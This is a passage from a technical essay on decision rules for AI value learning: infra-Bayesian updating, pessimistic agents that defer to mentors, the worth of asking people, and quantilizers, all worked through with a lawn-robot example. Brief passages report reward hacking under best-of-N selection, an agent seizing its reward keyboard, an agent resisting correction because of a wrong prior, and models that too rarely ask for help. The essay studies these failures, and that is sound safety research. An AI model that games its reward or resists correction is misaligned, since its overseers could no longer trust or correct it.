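Kosoy also uses the prior to answer the charge that the theory is paranoid. A reader of the original posts objected that the worst that could happen to anyone in the next few seconds is a fatal stroke, and nobody chooses their actions with that in mind. Kosoy answered that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. It would assume the worst only about things it doesn't know and can't learn.

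The lawn example shows that the prior matters. A plain maximin robot crossed the grass because doing so would gain one point if the load was already broken (hypothesis C). If C is instead a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.1, that point counts for a tenth of a point and can decide the choice only if the actions score almost equally under the other hypotheses. But if the designer puts C into the same credal set as A and B, C determines the choice again. The designer still has to decide which doubts get weights and which go inside a set, a distinction Soares considered arbitrary.

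### Updating without abandoning the plan

Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a credal set, the obvious way to update on an observation, can make an agent abandon its own best plan, as the lawn robot would.

Suppose the robot gives A and B a probability of one half each. It knows that its owner is either attentive or absent-minded, but assigns no probabilities to these two models. It compares plans before watching the owner. Always going round is worth 4.5 under both models. Going round if the owner crosses and stopping if the owner goes round is worth 4.75 with an attentive owner but 3.75 with an absent-minded one. The first plan has the better worst case, and no other plan guarantees more than 4.5.

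The owner then goes round. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.1 if the owner is attentive and 0.5 if not, so going round is now worth 2.5 or 4.5, and stopping is worth 3. A robot that compares only the worst cases will stop, because 2.5 is less than 3. It drops its plan because of an observation the plan had already allowed for.

The plan was good because each branch made up for the other's weakness. With an attentive owner, going round does badly on mornings when the owner goes round but well on mornings when the owner crosses. If the robot forgets the mornings that didn't happen, it can no longer take this into account. Kosoy and Appel fix this by keeping the value of those mornings in an offset, a number that the agent adds to the value of whatever it does next. In this table, the robot's plan for a crossing was to go round, and each figure includes the probability of the event.

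| Owner model | Offset: value if the owner had crossed | Going round now | Stopping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Absent-minded | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Adding the offset gives 4.5 and 4.5 for going round, and 4.75 and 3.75 for stopping. The worst case is 4.5 for going round and 3.75 for stopping, the same as before the robot looked, so it keeps to its plan. Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the offset with a coin-guessing game. In that game, the obvious method makes two answers look equally good, although one belongs to a plan that guarantees 0.5 and the other to a plan that guarantees 0.25.

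In general, each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution, possibly scaled down, and b is the offset. The value of a plan with reward f is the total of f weighted by m, plus b. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes as follows:

m → the part of m inside L

b → b + the reward expected from the part of m outside L

The agent then rescales all the pairs together so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change how it ranks its options. Kosoy and Appel call a set of such pairs an infradistribution. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy acknowledges in the Filan interview that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update in different mathematical terms.

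This update answers one of the objections to worst-case rules. In the earlier urn example, an agent tossed a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then wanted to swap its bet for a known chance of 0.4. The update adds an offset for the payoff the agent would have expected if the coin had landed the other way. Keeping the bet is then worth 0.5 and swapping it is worth 0.35, so the agent keeps the bet.

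The drawback is that the agent can no longer separate what it believes from what it wants. Kosoy told Filan that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if the event had not happened. If a robot's owner has just gone round and the robot ignores how well it would have done after a crossing, it ends up with a policy that it would have rejected at the start. A Bayesian will still find it strange that the robot should care about a crossing that didn't happen.

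### The regret guarantee

Consistency doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything. Appel and Kosoy (2025) study learning by an agent that, in each of T rounds, chooses an action, observes the result and calculates its reward. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe to each action a. In every round the environment can use any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

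Let f^M(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under M. The best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M is then the highest value of f^M(a) over all actions. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy π as

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ of [T × max over a of f^M(a) − expected total reward of π in θ]

where θ ranges over all environments consistent with M. Regret has usually meant the shortfall from the best obtainable result, but here it is the shortfall from the best guaranteed one. A lawn robot that admits both A and B and always stops has no regret in this sense, even if A is true and crossing would have earned 10. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because earlier work had found robust environments in which the regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

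For their algorithm, called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), they prove that

REG(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β ÷ T)

for every model M in the agent's set of hypotheses H. The term dec_ε(H) measures how much reward the agent may have to give up while it still can't tell some of its hypotheses apart. The total inaccuracy of its predictions over the run is at most β, and their total over-optimism is at most α. Each of these two limits may fail with probability δ. If dec_ε(H) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow more slowly than T, the regret also grows more slowly than T. The average shortfall per round then falls towards zero. Appel and Kosoy also prove a converse: if dec_ε(H) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this at any power-law rate.

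The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever and the predictions have to improve. Another bettor profits whenever the market's predicted reward is too high, which limits over-optimism. With a finite number of hypotheses N, β is at most ln(2N/δ), so doubling N adds only about 0.7 to this bound.

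The theorem makes the reply about paranoia more precise. Several models can be true at once, and the bound holds for all of them, so in the long run the agent has to do about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose the lawn robot received its reward after each trip, and that going round always earned at least 6 on average. The weaker hypothesis that it earns at least 2 would also be true, but an agent with low regret under both hypotheses would still have to average about 6 or more in the long run.

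The guarantee still requires at least one of the sets to contain the true environment. This is a much weaker condition than requiring one exact hypothesis to be true, though a designer could fail to meet it. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. Appel and Kosoy prove that when an agent repeats a task in a finite set of situations, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of repetitions, so quadrupling the repetitions about halves the average regret per repetition. Whether a fast algorithm can match this rate is an open question.

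### The trap bandit

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent that uses these sets and updates, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles only some simple games against a predictor and small bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. It stores only the corners of each set, which is enough because the update moves corners without creating new ones.

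In one test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but unknown and possibly hostile forces could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm, so this test shows only that some priors are bad.

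Their trap bandit is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens, but in a risky world the better arm is a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in this table are greedy: they always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret again has its usual meaning.

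| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

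This happens only if the prior is very wrong. The reported regrets fit a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent picks the trap. At that rate, the trap is worth picking only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian who thought safe and risky worlds equally likely would therefore have avoided it too.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost more points through caution than it saved by avoiding catastrophes. Picking the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so its regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices, almost the whole run. The catastrophes it avoided happened to a Bayesian agent at a rate of 0.015 per run. At 1,000 points each, they lost the Bayesian about 15 points a run.

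This agent also assumed the worst about something it could have learned by trying the better arm, though trying it carried some risk. It assumed the worst because the researchers had put the safe and risky worlds into one set. If they had made the two worlds separate hypotheses with weights, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian, and its behaviour would have depended on the weights. The experiment is therefore a fair test of caution, but not of Kosoy's claim that the theory is pessimistic only about what an agent can't learn. The researchers note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that the agent has yet to be extended to large problems.

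### Values under the minimum

The theory was designed for uncertainty about how the world behaves, but a value learner is also unsure what counts as a good result. The most direct way to apply it is to put the competing models of the person into the credal set. The following table gives the lawn robot's expected values after it has seen its owner cross. The calculation starts from even odds on A and B and includes the perverse owner, who usually picks the worse option.

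| Owner model | P(A) | Cross | Go round | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 | 8 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Absent-minded | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Perverse | 0.1 | −8 | 2.5 | 3 |

As before, a robot that assumes the worst of the first two models goes round, which has a worst-case expected value of 4.5. Adding the perverse owner to the set lowers that value to 2.5, and the robot stops.

The robot would also have stopped if the owner had gone round, because A would then have had a probability of 0.1 under the attentive model. Either observation widens the probability of A from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which statisticians call dilation. The robot therefore stops whatever it sees, although it would have gone round if it had never looked.

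The update with an offset gives a different result. Before the robot watches its owner, always going round is worth 4.5 under all three models, and no plan guarantees more. After a crossing, the offset keeps the worst total for going round at 4.5, against 2.75 for stopping, so the robot goes round. In effect, the robot ignores the crossing, which could be evidence for either A or B. This is more sensible than stopping for fear of the worst case, but it means the robot has learned nothing from its owner. Its choice depends entirely on the designer's even odds for A and B. If the designer won't supply those odds and takes the minimum over A and B as well, the robot stops.

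Kosoy's defence against the charge of paranoia is much weaker for values than for facts. An agent can learn that strokes are rare, but it can never learn from watching its owner whether the owner is attentive or perverse. This agent therefore assumes the worst about what the owner wants.

In an online discussion, one reader asked whether an infra-Bayesian value learner should treat the unknown human utility function as part of the environment, so that Murphy picks the most pessimistic version the evidence still allows. The reader also asked whether such an agent would have any reason to learn more about what people want. Another participant replied that which utility function makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent plans for the worst, the right function may look strange to the people whose values it is supposed to represent. This would be an obstacle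 for any method in which people check what the machine has learned about them.

For example, suppose the lawn robot minimises over the attentive and absent-minded models, and its designer wants it to cross after seeing the owner cross. The designer would have to enter a value above −1 for crossing when the owner minds, although the owner's true figure is −10. The robot would then do what the designer wanted, but an owner who inspected its numbers would think it had badly misunderstood their preferences.

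The regret theorem doesn't cover this use of the theory. Appel and Kosoy assume a known reward function, so the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. A robot that has carried a load across the grass observes the tracks and the delivered load, but not how much its owner minds the tracks. The theorem can guarantee good results for a robot that is unsure how people will behave, provided the robot can tell how good the results are.

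### Kosoy's proposals for inferring a user's goals

Kosoy's own approach to learning values builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism instead of starting from a list of reward functions. In this version of the theory, hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside, including the programs it runs. Kosoy told Filan that the agent tests whether the universe runs a program by imagining that the program had produced a different output and checking whether the physical world would then look different. A person's decision-making counts as a program in this sense.

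In a proposal called PreDCA, a machine would use this test to find the programs running around it, decide which are agents, identify its user among them, and infer the user's utility function to help the user. A utility function would score well if it is simple and few randomly chosen policies would do as well by it as the user does. This excludes several of the absurd explanations that a preference for simplicity alone could not rule out. The reverse of a competent user's utility function scores badly because almost any random policy does better by it than the user does. A function that gives everything the same reward also scores badly because every policy does equally well by it.

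The scoring depends on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and a machine that relied on it would get a perverse owner's wishes backwards. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the designer, not from the credal sets.

Physicalism also restricts which values a machine can have. The agent's utility function depends on which programs are running and what they output. Kosoy's construction requires that running more programs never makes things worse, because the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running somewhere, at a level of detail it hasn't noticed. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, and nothing the agent did could change that. But people do want some things not to happen, such as suffering. Kosoy called this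 restriction the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. Kosoy also told Filan that the original article on physicalism proved no bounds on an agent's losses.

In 2021, Kosoy proposed a method that avoids inferring a utility function. It aims to ensure that the machine never leaves users worse off, judged by their own beliefs, than they would have been without it. Users regularly report how likely they think they are to succeed or fail at their task, and the machine learns which actions tend to improve those reports. It then picks among actions that the user might have taken anyway, which limits the harm it can do if it misjudges one. The safety argument relies on users being good judges of how likely they are to fail in the near future.

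## Asking the person: pessimistic agents and the worth of information

The lawn robot could ask its owner whether wheels on the grass matter. Suppose asking takes c points off its score, because it uses the owner's time, and the owner always answers correctly. The robot then crosses if A is true, which is worth 10 points, and stops if B is true, which is worth 3. The largest c it should accept depends on its decision rule.

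### What each rule would pay

| Rule | Without asking | With asking | Asks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, P(A) = 0.9 | Cross: 8 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − c = 9.3 − c | c is below 1.3 |
| Maximin | Stop: at least 3 | At least 3 − c | Never, if c is above 0 |
| Minimax regret | Go round: regret at most 3 | Regret c under A and B | c is below 3 |
| Minimax regret with a weighted coin | Expected regret at most 2.6 | Regret c under A and B | c is below 2.6 |
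| Lowest expected value, P(A) from 0.5 to 0.9 | Go round: at least 4.5 | At least 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − c = 6.5 − c | c is below 2 |

For a robot that maximises expected value, the value of a correct answer equals the regret it expects without one. This value reaches its maximum of 2.6 under the least favourable prior, so the regret rule with a coin gives the same limit.

An answer helps only where it changes what the robot does. For a robot that would otherwise stop, it is worth 7 points if A is true and nothing if B is true. Maximin looks only at the worst case, which is B with or without the answer, so the 7 points don't count. In general, a maximin agent compares

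minₕ V*(h) − c with maxₐ minₕ V(a, h)

where V*(h) is again the value of the best action under h. Apart from c, the two are equal whenever one action guarantees as much as the agent could get in the least favourable case if it knew the truth. Stopping does this on the lawn. If every value in column B were ten times as large, no action would. Going round would guarantee 7 and asking would guarantee 10 − c, so even a maximin robot would pay up to 3 points.

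When a robot uses a set of probabilities, more doubt about its model of the owner widens the set and reduces the number of points it will give up to find out what the owner wants. If it also considers the perverse owner, P(A) can be as low as 0.1. Without asking, the robot would then stop and get 3 points. Asking guarantees only 3.7 − c points, so the robot asks only if c is below 0.7.

Maximin can also justify ignoring free evidence. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a policy maker whose data, however plentiful, may not show whether a new policy is better than the old one. They prove that under maximin it is optimal to keep the old policy whatever the data show. Savage criticized maximin for this in 1951, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes him calling it "ultrapessimistic".

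Savage thought that minimax regret escaped the objection. It does in the lawn example, but not always. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) constructs an example in which the flaw affects minimax regret but not maximin. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) takes up the dispute.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent can plan for the worst and still learn from people if it uses a different rule to decide when to consult them. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Its hypotheses are world-models that predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. At each step, the agent selects world-models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value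 over these models.

If the posterior for A is 0.9 and β is 0.95, the lawn robot keeps both A and B and plans to stop. If β is 0.85, A alone is enough, so the robot plans to cross. The probabilities determine only which models stay in the set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent also uses them to weight its hypotheses.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to hand the choice to a mentor, such as a human supervisor. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, along with one model of how the mentor behaves, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if

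mentor's value in the sampled world > agent's worst-case value + a random positive number

It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the robot is sure that its mentor would pick the best action, and rescales the lawn values so that −10 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Stopping is then worth 0.65. If the robot draws A, the mentor's value is 1, which is 0.35 higher. If the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, it has a 17.5% chance of being below 0.35. If the robot draws B, the mentor would stop too, so deferring gains nothing. The robot therefore defers on 0.9 × 17.5%, or about 16%, of such occasions. It consults the mentor because of the possible gain under A, which maximin ignores.

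### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, to within any given margin, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time.

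The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. Consider a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever, and let r be its prior probability divided by w. Then

P(the agent is never the one to cause E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (r × w)

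Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If β is close enough to 1, the more pessimistic model stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers, even if it has no description of E and can't recognise that E is bad. This protection for people depends on non-identifiability, which is usually an obstacle in value learning.

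The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and r is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which should raise the probability of the true model. The theorem also covers good events, so a cautious enough agent won't try unprecedented improvements either.

All of this assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy are among the agent's hypotheses. The rewards it observes must stay above some positive minimum, and its models must be able to detect the event in question. The agent also needs more computation than any real machine has, except when the set of models is very simple. The results about performance and deferral hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to converge.

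The theorems don't require a good mentor, but the agent is only as safe as its mentor. If the lawn's owner minds it being crossed but keeps crossing it out of habit, crossing has plenty of precedents, and the safety theorem doesn't rule it out. The agent in the theorems also observes a reward at each step, unlike the lawn robot.

A reward signal can leave open what the designers wanted. Cohen and Hutter imagine one model in which reward is whatever number an operator types, and another in which it measures how satisfied the operators are. An agent that considers both models plausible and plans for the worst case has little to gain from seizing the keyboard, because that would not satisfy the operators. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

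### Later agents that ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that only imitates. The agent keeps the most probable models of a demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to the lawn owner crossing, another assigns 50%, and the only alternative is going round. The robot crosses with probability 0.5, goes round with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.4.

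They prove that the sum of the cubed asking probabilities has a finite expected value, so questions must become rare but need not stop. For example, an agent that asks at step t with probability 1/√t meets this condition, and it asks about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in its first million.

In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem is far less encouraging, since its limit on the total is about 10⁵⁰ if all half a million models start out equally likely. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues consider one of the main weaknesses of their results.

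In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using this imitator as the trusted policy that a reward-maximising agent must stay close to. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. Nobody has a practical approximation of the imitator yet, and the paper lists the continuing need for human help as a limitation.

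Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a Bayesian posterior in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. However, both the rate of asking and the chance of doing worse than the mentor can approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, and if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

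*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The agent works out what it would do, then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked and the mentor did the same thing. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks again. The agent never observes rewards, so it is more like the lawn robot than Cohen and Hutter's agent is. However, it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

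With n features describing each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2))

Leaving out constant factors, the agent would need to ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is barely better than asking at every step, and that their agent has to measure similarity perfectly. They also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that an agent can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor. The mentor must never do anything unsafe and must sometimes choose the best action, and the agent must have only finitely many situations and hypotheses to consider.

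### The price of a question

Practical systems mostly use some version of the expected-value rule. *PACT* (2026), on robots that help people with a series of tasks, tests a method that asks when

estimated probability that a question is needed > cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake

A robot about to cross the lawn makes a mistake only if B is true. B has a probability of 0.1, and the mistake would lose 13 points. The robot should therefore ask the person when c ÷ 13 is less than 0.1, which gives the same limit of 1.3 for c as before.

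The loss from asking isn't always fixed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have answered itself may hold up one that only the person can answer. An agent with other work to do while it waits loses less by asking early, which can increase the demand on the person. It can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one in time.

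According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should defer when it expects the other person to do better, so being unsure is not enough reason to defer. If P(A) is 0.5, the lawn robot gets 4.5 points on average by going round, but only 2.25 by handing the choice to an absent-minded owner who is equally likely to cross or go round. The survey distinguishes deferring from asking for clarification, where the agent still makes the decision. Clarification can reveal what someone wants, but asking people for facts they may not know wastes questions.

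Methods for choosing questions, such as Regan and Boutilier's regret-based method and Bajgar and colleagues' active Bayesian IRL, reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. However, an agent that can tell when it should ask may still not ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested language models on 156 scenarios, and every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

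### When the answers can be wrong

Suppose the owner's answers are right nine times in ten, and the errors are unrelated to whatever made the owner annoyed. The robot starts with P(A) at 0.9. If the owner says they don't mind, P(A) rises to 0.988 and the robot crosses. If the owner says they do mind, P(A) falls to 0.5 and the robot goes round. Asking therefore has an expected value of 8.81 − c, so the robot will ask only if c is at most 0.81, compared with 1.3 for a perfect answer.

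If the robot took the owner at their word and stopped, its expected value would be 8.54 − c. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions.

That advantage depends on the agent having a good model of the person. If the robot believes that its owner's answers are right less than 69% of the time, it will cross even after the owner objects, so it has no reason to ask. If that belief is wrong and the owner does mind, crossing loses 13 points. *The Veto Variable* also cites an argument by Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about a person's rationality or values may resist correction, even in a framework designed to make it defer.

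A robot that plans for the worst still needs a model of how its owner's answers relate to the truth. Without one, a robot that gives A and B even odds will go round the lawn whatever the owner says, much as the infra-Bayesian robot ignored its owner's crossing. If the answers were always wrong, crossing or stopping according to them would be worth −3.5. *When Ignorance is Bliss* proves a general result of this kind, in which the best worst-case choice is to ignore the information. In the lawn example, an answer is worth something to this robot only if the designer can assure it that the owner is right more than 80% of the time.

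## Satisficing and quantilizing: limiting how hard the agent optimises

A robot that can't find out what its owner wants by watching or asking can still limit the harm from a wrong score by optimising it less hard than it could. After seeing its attentive owner cross the lawn, the robot scores crossing at 8, going round at 6.5 and stopping at 3. Satisficers, quantilizers and similar agents use such scores without determining whether they are right.

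### Why a required level is not enough

A satisficer with a required score of 6 could still cross the lawn every time. Extreme actions often meet the requirement because they score well. For example, the short cut through the flower bed, worth 20 under A and −12 under B, would score 16.8. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) notes a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is a very effective way to reach a required level.

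A satisficer therefore needs a second rule for choosing among acceptable actions. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. It picks the option with the highest value of

number of tries × (average reward so far − required level)

Suppose the required level is 0.3. An option with an average of 0.4 over seven tries gets 0.7, and one with an average of 0.6 over two tries gets 0.6. The agent picks the first because it has stronger evidence that this option is good enough. The paper proves that if any option is good enough, the agent eventually picks only such options. But if only the best option reaches the required level, satisficing is the same as optimising, as in the lawn example with a required score of 7.

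### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a more precise form of satisficing. It requires a base distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as how often a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among those at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

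Suppose people carrying loads past a lawn cross it one time in ten, go round it half the time and otherwise stop. With q = 0.5, the best half of this probability is made up of 0.1 from crossing and 0.4 from going round. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the quantilizer's probabilities, which are 0.2 for crossing and 0.8 for going round.

| Action | Score | Base probability | Part in the best half | Quantilizer's probability |
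|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Go round | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stop | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer's average score is 6.8, compared with 5.25 for the base distribution and 8 for a robot that always crosses.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and P(a) the quantilizer's. By construction, P(a) is never more than γ(a) ÷ q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

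Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every cost function, including ones the designer never thought of. If B is true and the cost is regret, the base distribution has an expected regret of 0.1 × 13 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.8. The quantilizer has an expected regret of 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.4, which is within the limit of 3.6. A robot that always crosses has a regret of 13.

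A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, which gives it some protection against a wrong human model. When the owner crosses ten mornings in a row out of habit, the attentive model makes the robot almost certain of A. The scores rise to nearly 10, 7 and 3, but their order stays the same, so the robot still crosses only one time in five.

This protection disappears if the designer takes the base distribution from the same owner, because it then contains only crossings. The essay *when to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves, and the habitual owner violates this assumption.

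### A worst case over unknown costs

Quantilizing is also a form of maximin. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus an unknown cost, and the designer knows only that this cost averages at most k under the base distribution. An adversary does most harm by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The value that the agent can guarantee is therefore

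Σ P(a) × score(a) − k × max over a of [P(a) ÷ γ(a)]

For any limit 1/q on that factor, the best policy is a quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

If k is 1 on the lawn, always crossing guarantees 8 − 10 = −2, because it multiplies the base probability of crossing by ten. Copying the base distribution guarantees 4.25, and quantilizing with q = 0.5 guarantees 4.8. The best choice is q = 0.6, which guarantees about 5.1.

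The designer has to supply k, and a realistic value may allow little optimisation. If B is true, crossing is worth 18 points less than its score and going round 4.5 less, so the average shortfall under the base distribution is 4.05. With k that high, the best policy is to copy the base distribution. The adversary can put the cost on any action, so even stopping counts as risky, although it is worth 3 under both A and B.

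### What quantilizing gives up

The base distribution limits benefits in the same way as costs. If it gives a brilliant plan a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks that plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000. On the lawn, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 2.4 points on average if A is true. Lowering q to 0.1 removes this loss but makes the robot always cross.

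A series of individually likely steps can also form an unlikely plan. Suppose the grass recovers from an occasional crossing but dies if the robot crosses on three mornings in a row. Under the base distribution, three crossings in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the robot quantilizes separately each morning with q = 0.5, the probability rises to 8 in 1,000, an eightfold increase instead of a twofold one. Over n mornings, the factor can reach 2ⁿ.

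Quantilizing over complete three-day plans restores the twofold limit, but the average score falls from 6.8 a day to about 6.1. If the harm from separate mornings just adds up, quantilizing each morning is enough to keep the total within twice that of the base distribution. To rely on this, the designer would have to know that no serious harm comes from a combination of actions.

MIRI reports another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If the large benefits and harms roughly cancel, the base distribution may look acceptable on average, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q without increasing the benefits as much.

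Training a quantilizer is harder than defining one, and a proponent of risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a discussion published by Forethought. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-N sampling from the base distribution, which is nearly as good and can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of N. With N = 2, the lawn robot crosses 19% of the time, goes round 65% and stops 16%. Its expected regret under B is 3.1, again within the limit of 3.6.

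The limit becomes weaker as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that models controlling robots pick actions with over-optimistic scores more often as N rises. For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that stronger selection starts to do harm at one or more thresholds. Both papers discuss soft selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates so that a single overrated one doesn't decide it.

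### Aiming for a range

A satisficer has a minimum target but no maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that aims for a range instead. The user chooses one or more measurements and says which expected totals are acceptable. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

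Before acting, the algorithm works out a range of totals that the agent can reach from each situation. At each step, it picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer likes. It then randomises between this action and others, giving the candidate the highest probability that keeps the expected total within the target range. After the agent acts, the algorithm sets a new target that is still reachable and keeps the overall expected total acceptable.

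Suppose the lawn robot aims for an expected score between 5 and 6, and prefers actions that leave no tracks. Without the score target it would stop, which scores only 3, so it must sometimes take a higher-scoring action. For example, it can stop three times in seven and go round otherwise, for an expected score of 5. By contrast, a satisficer with a required score of 5 could cross every time, and a quantilizer always gives some probability to the highest-scoring action in its base distribution.

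Dima and colleagues point out that their agent can start as a satisficer, with the highest possible total as its upper limit, and that this limit can still fall as the agent narrows its targets. The agent then avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

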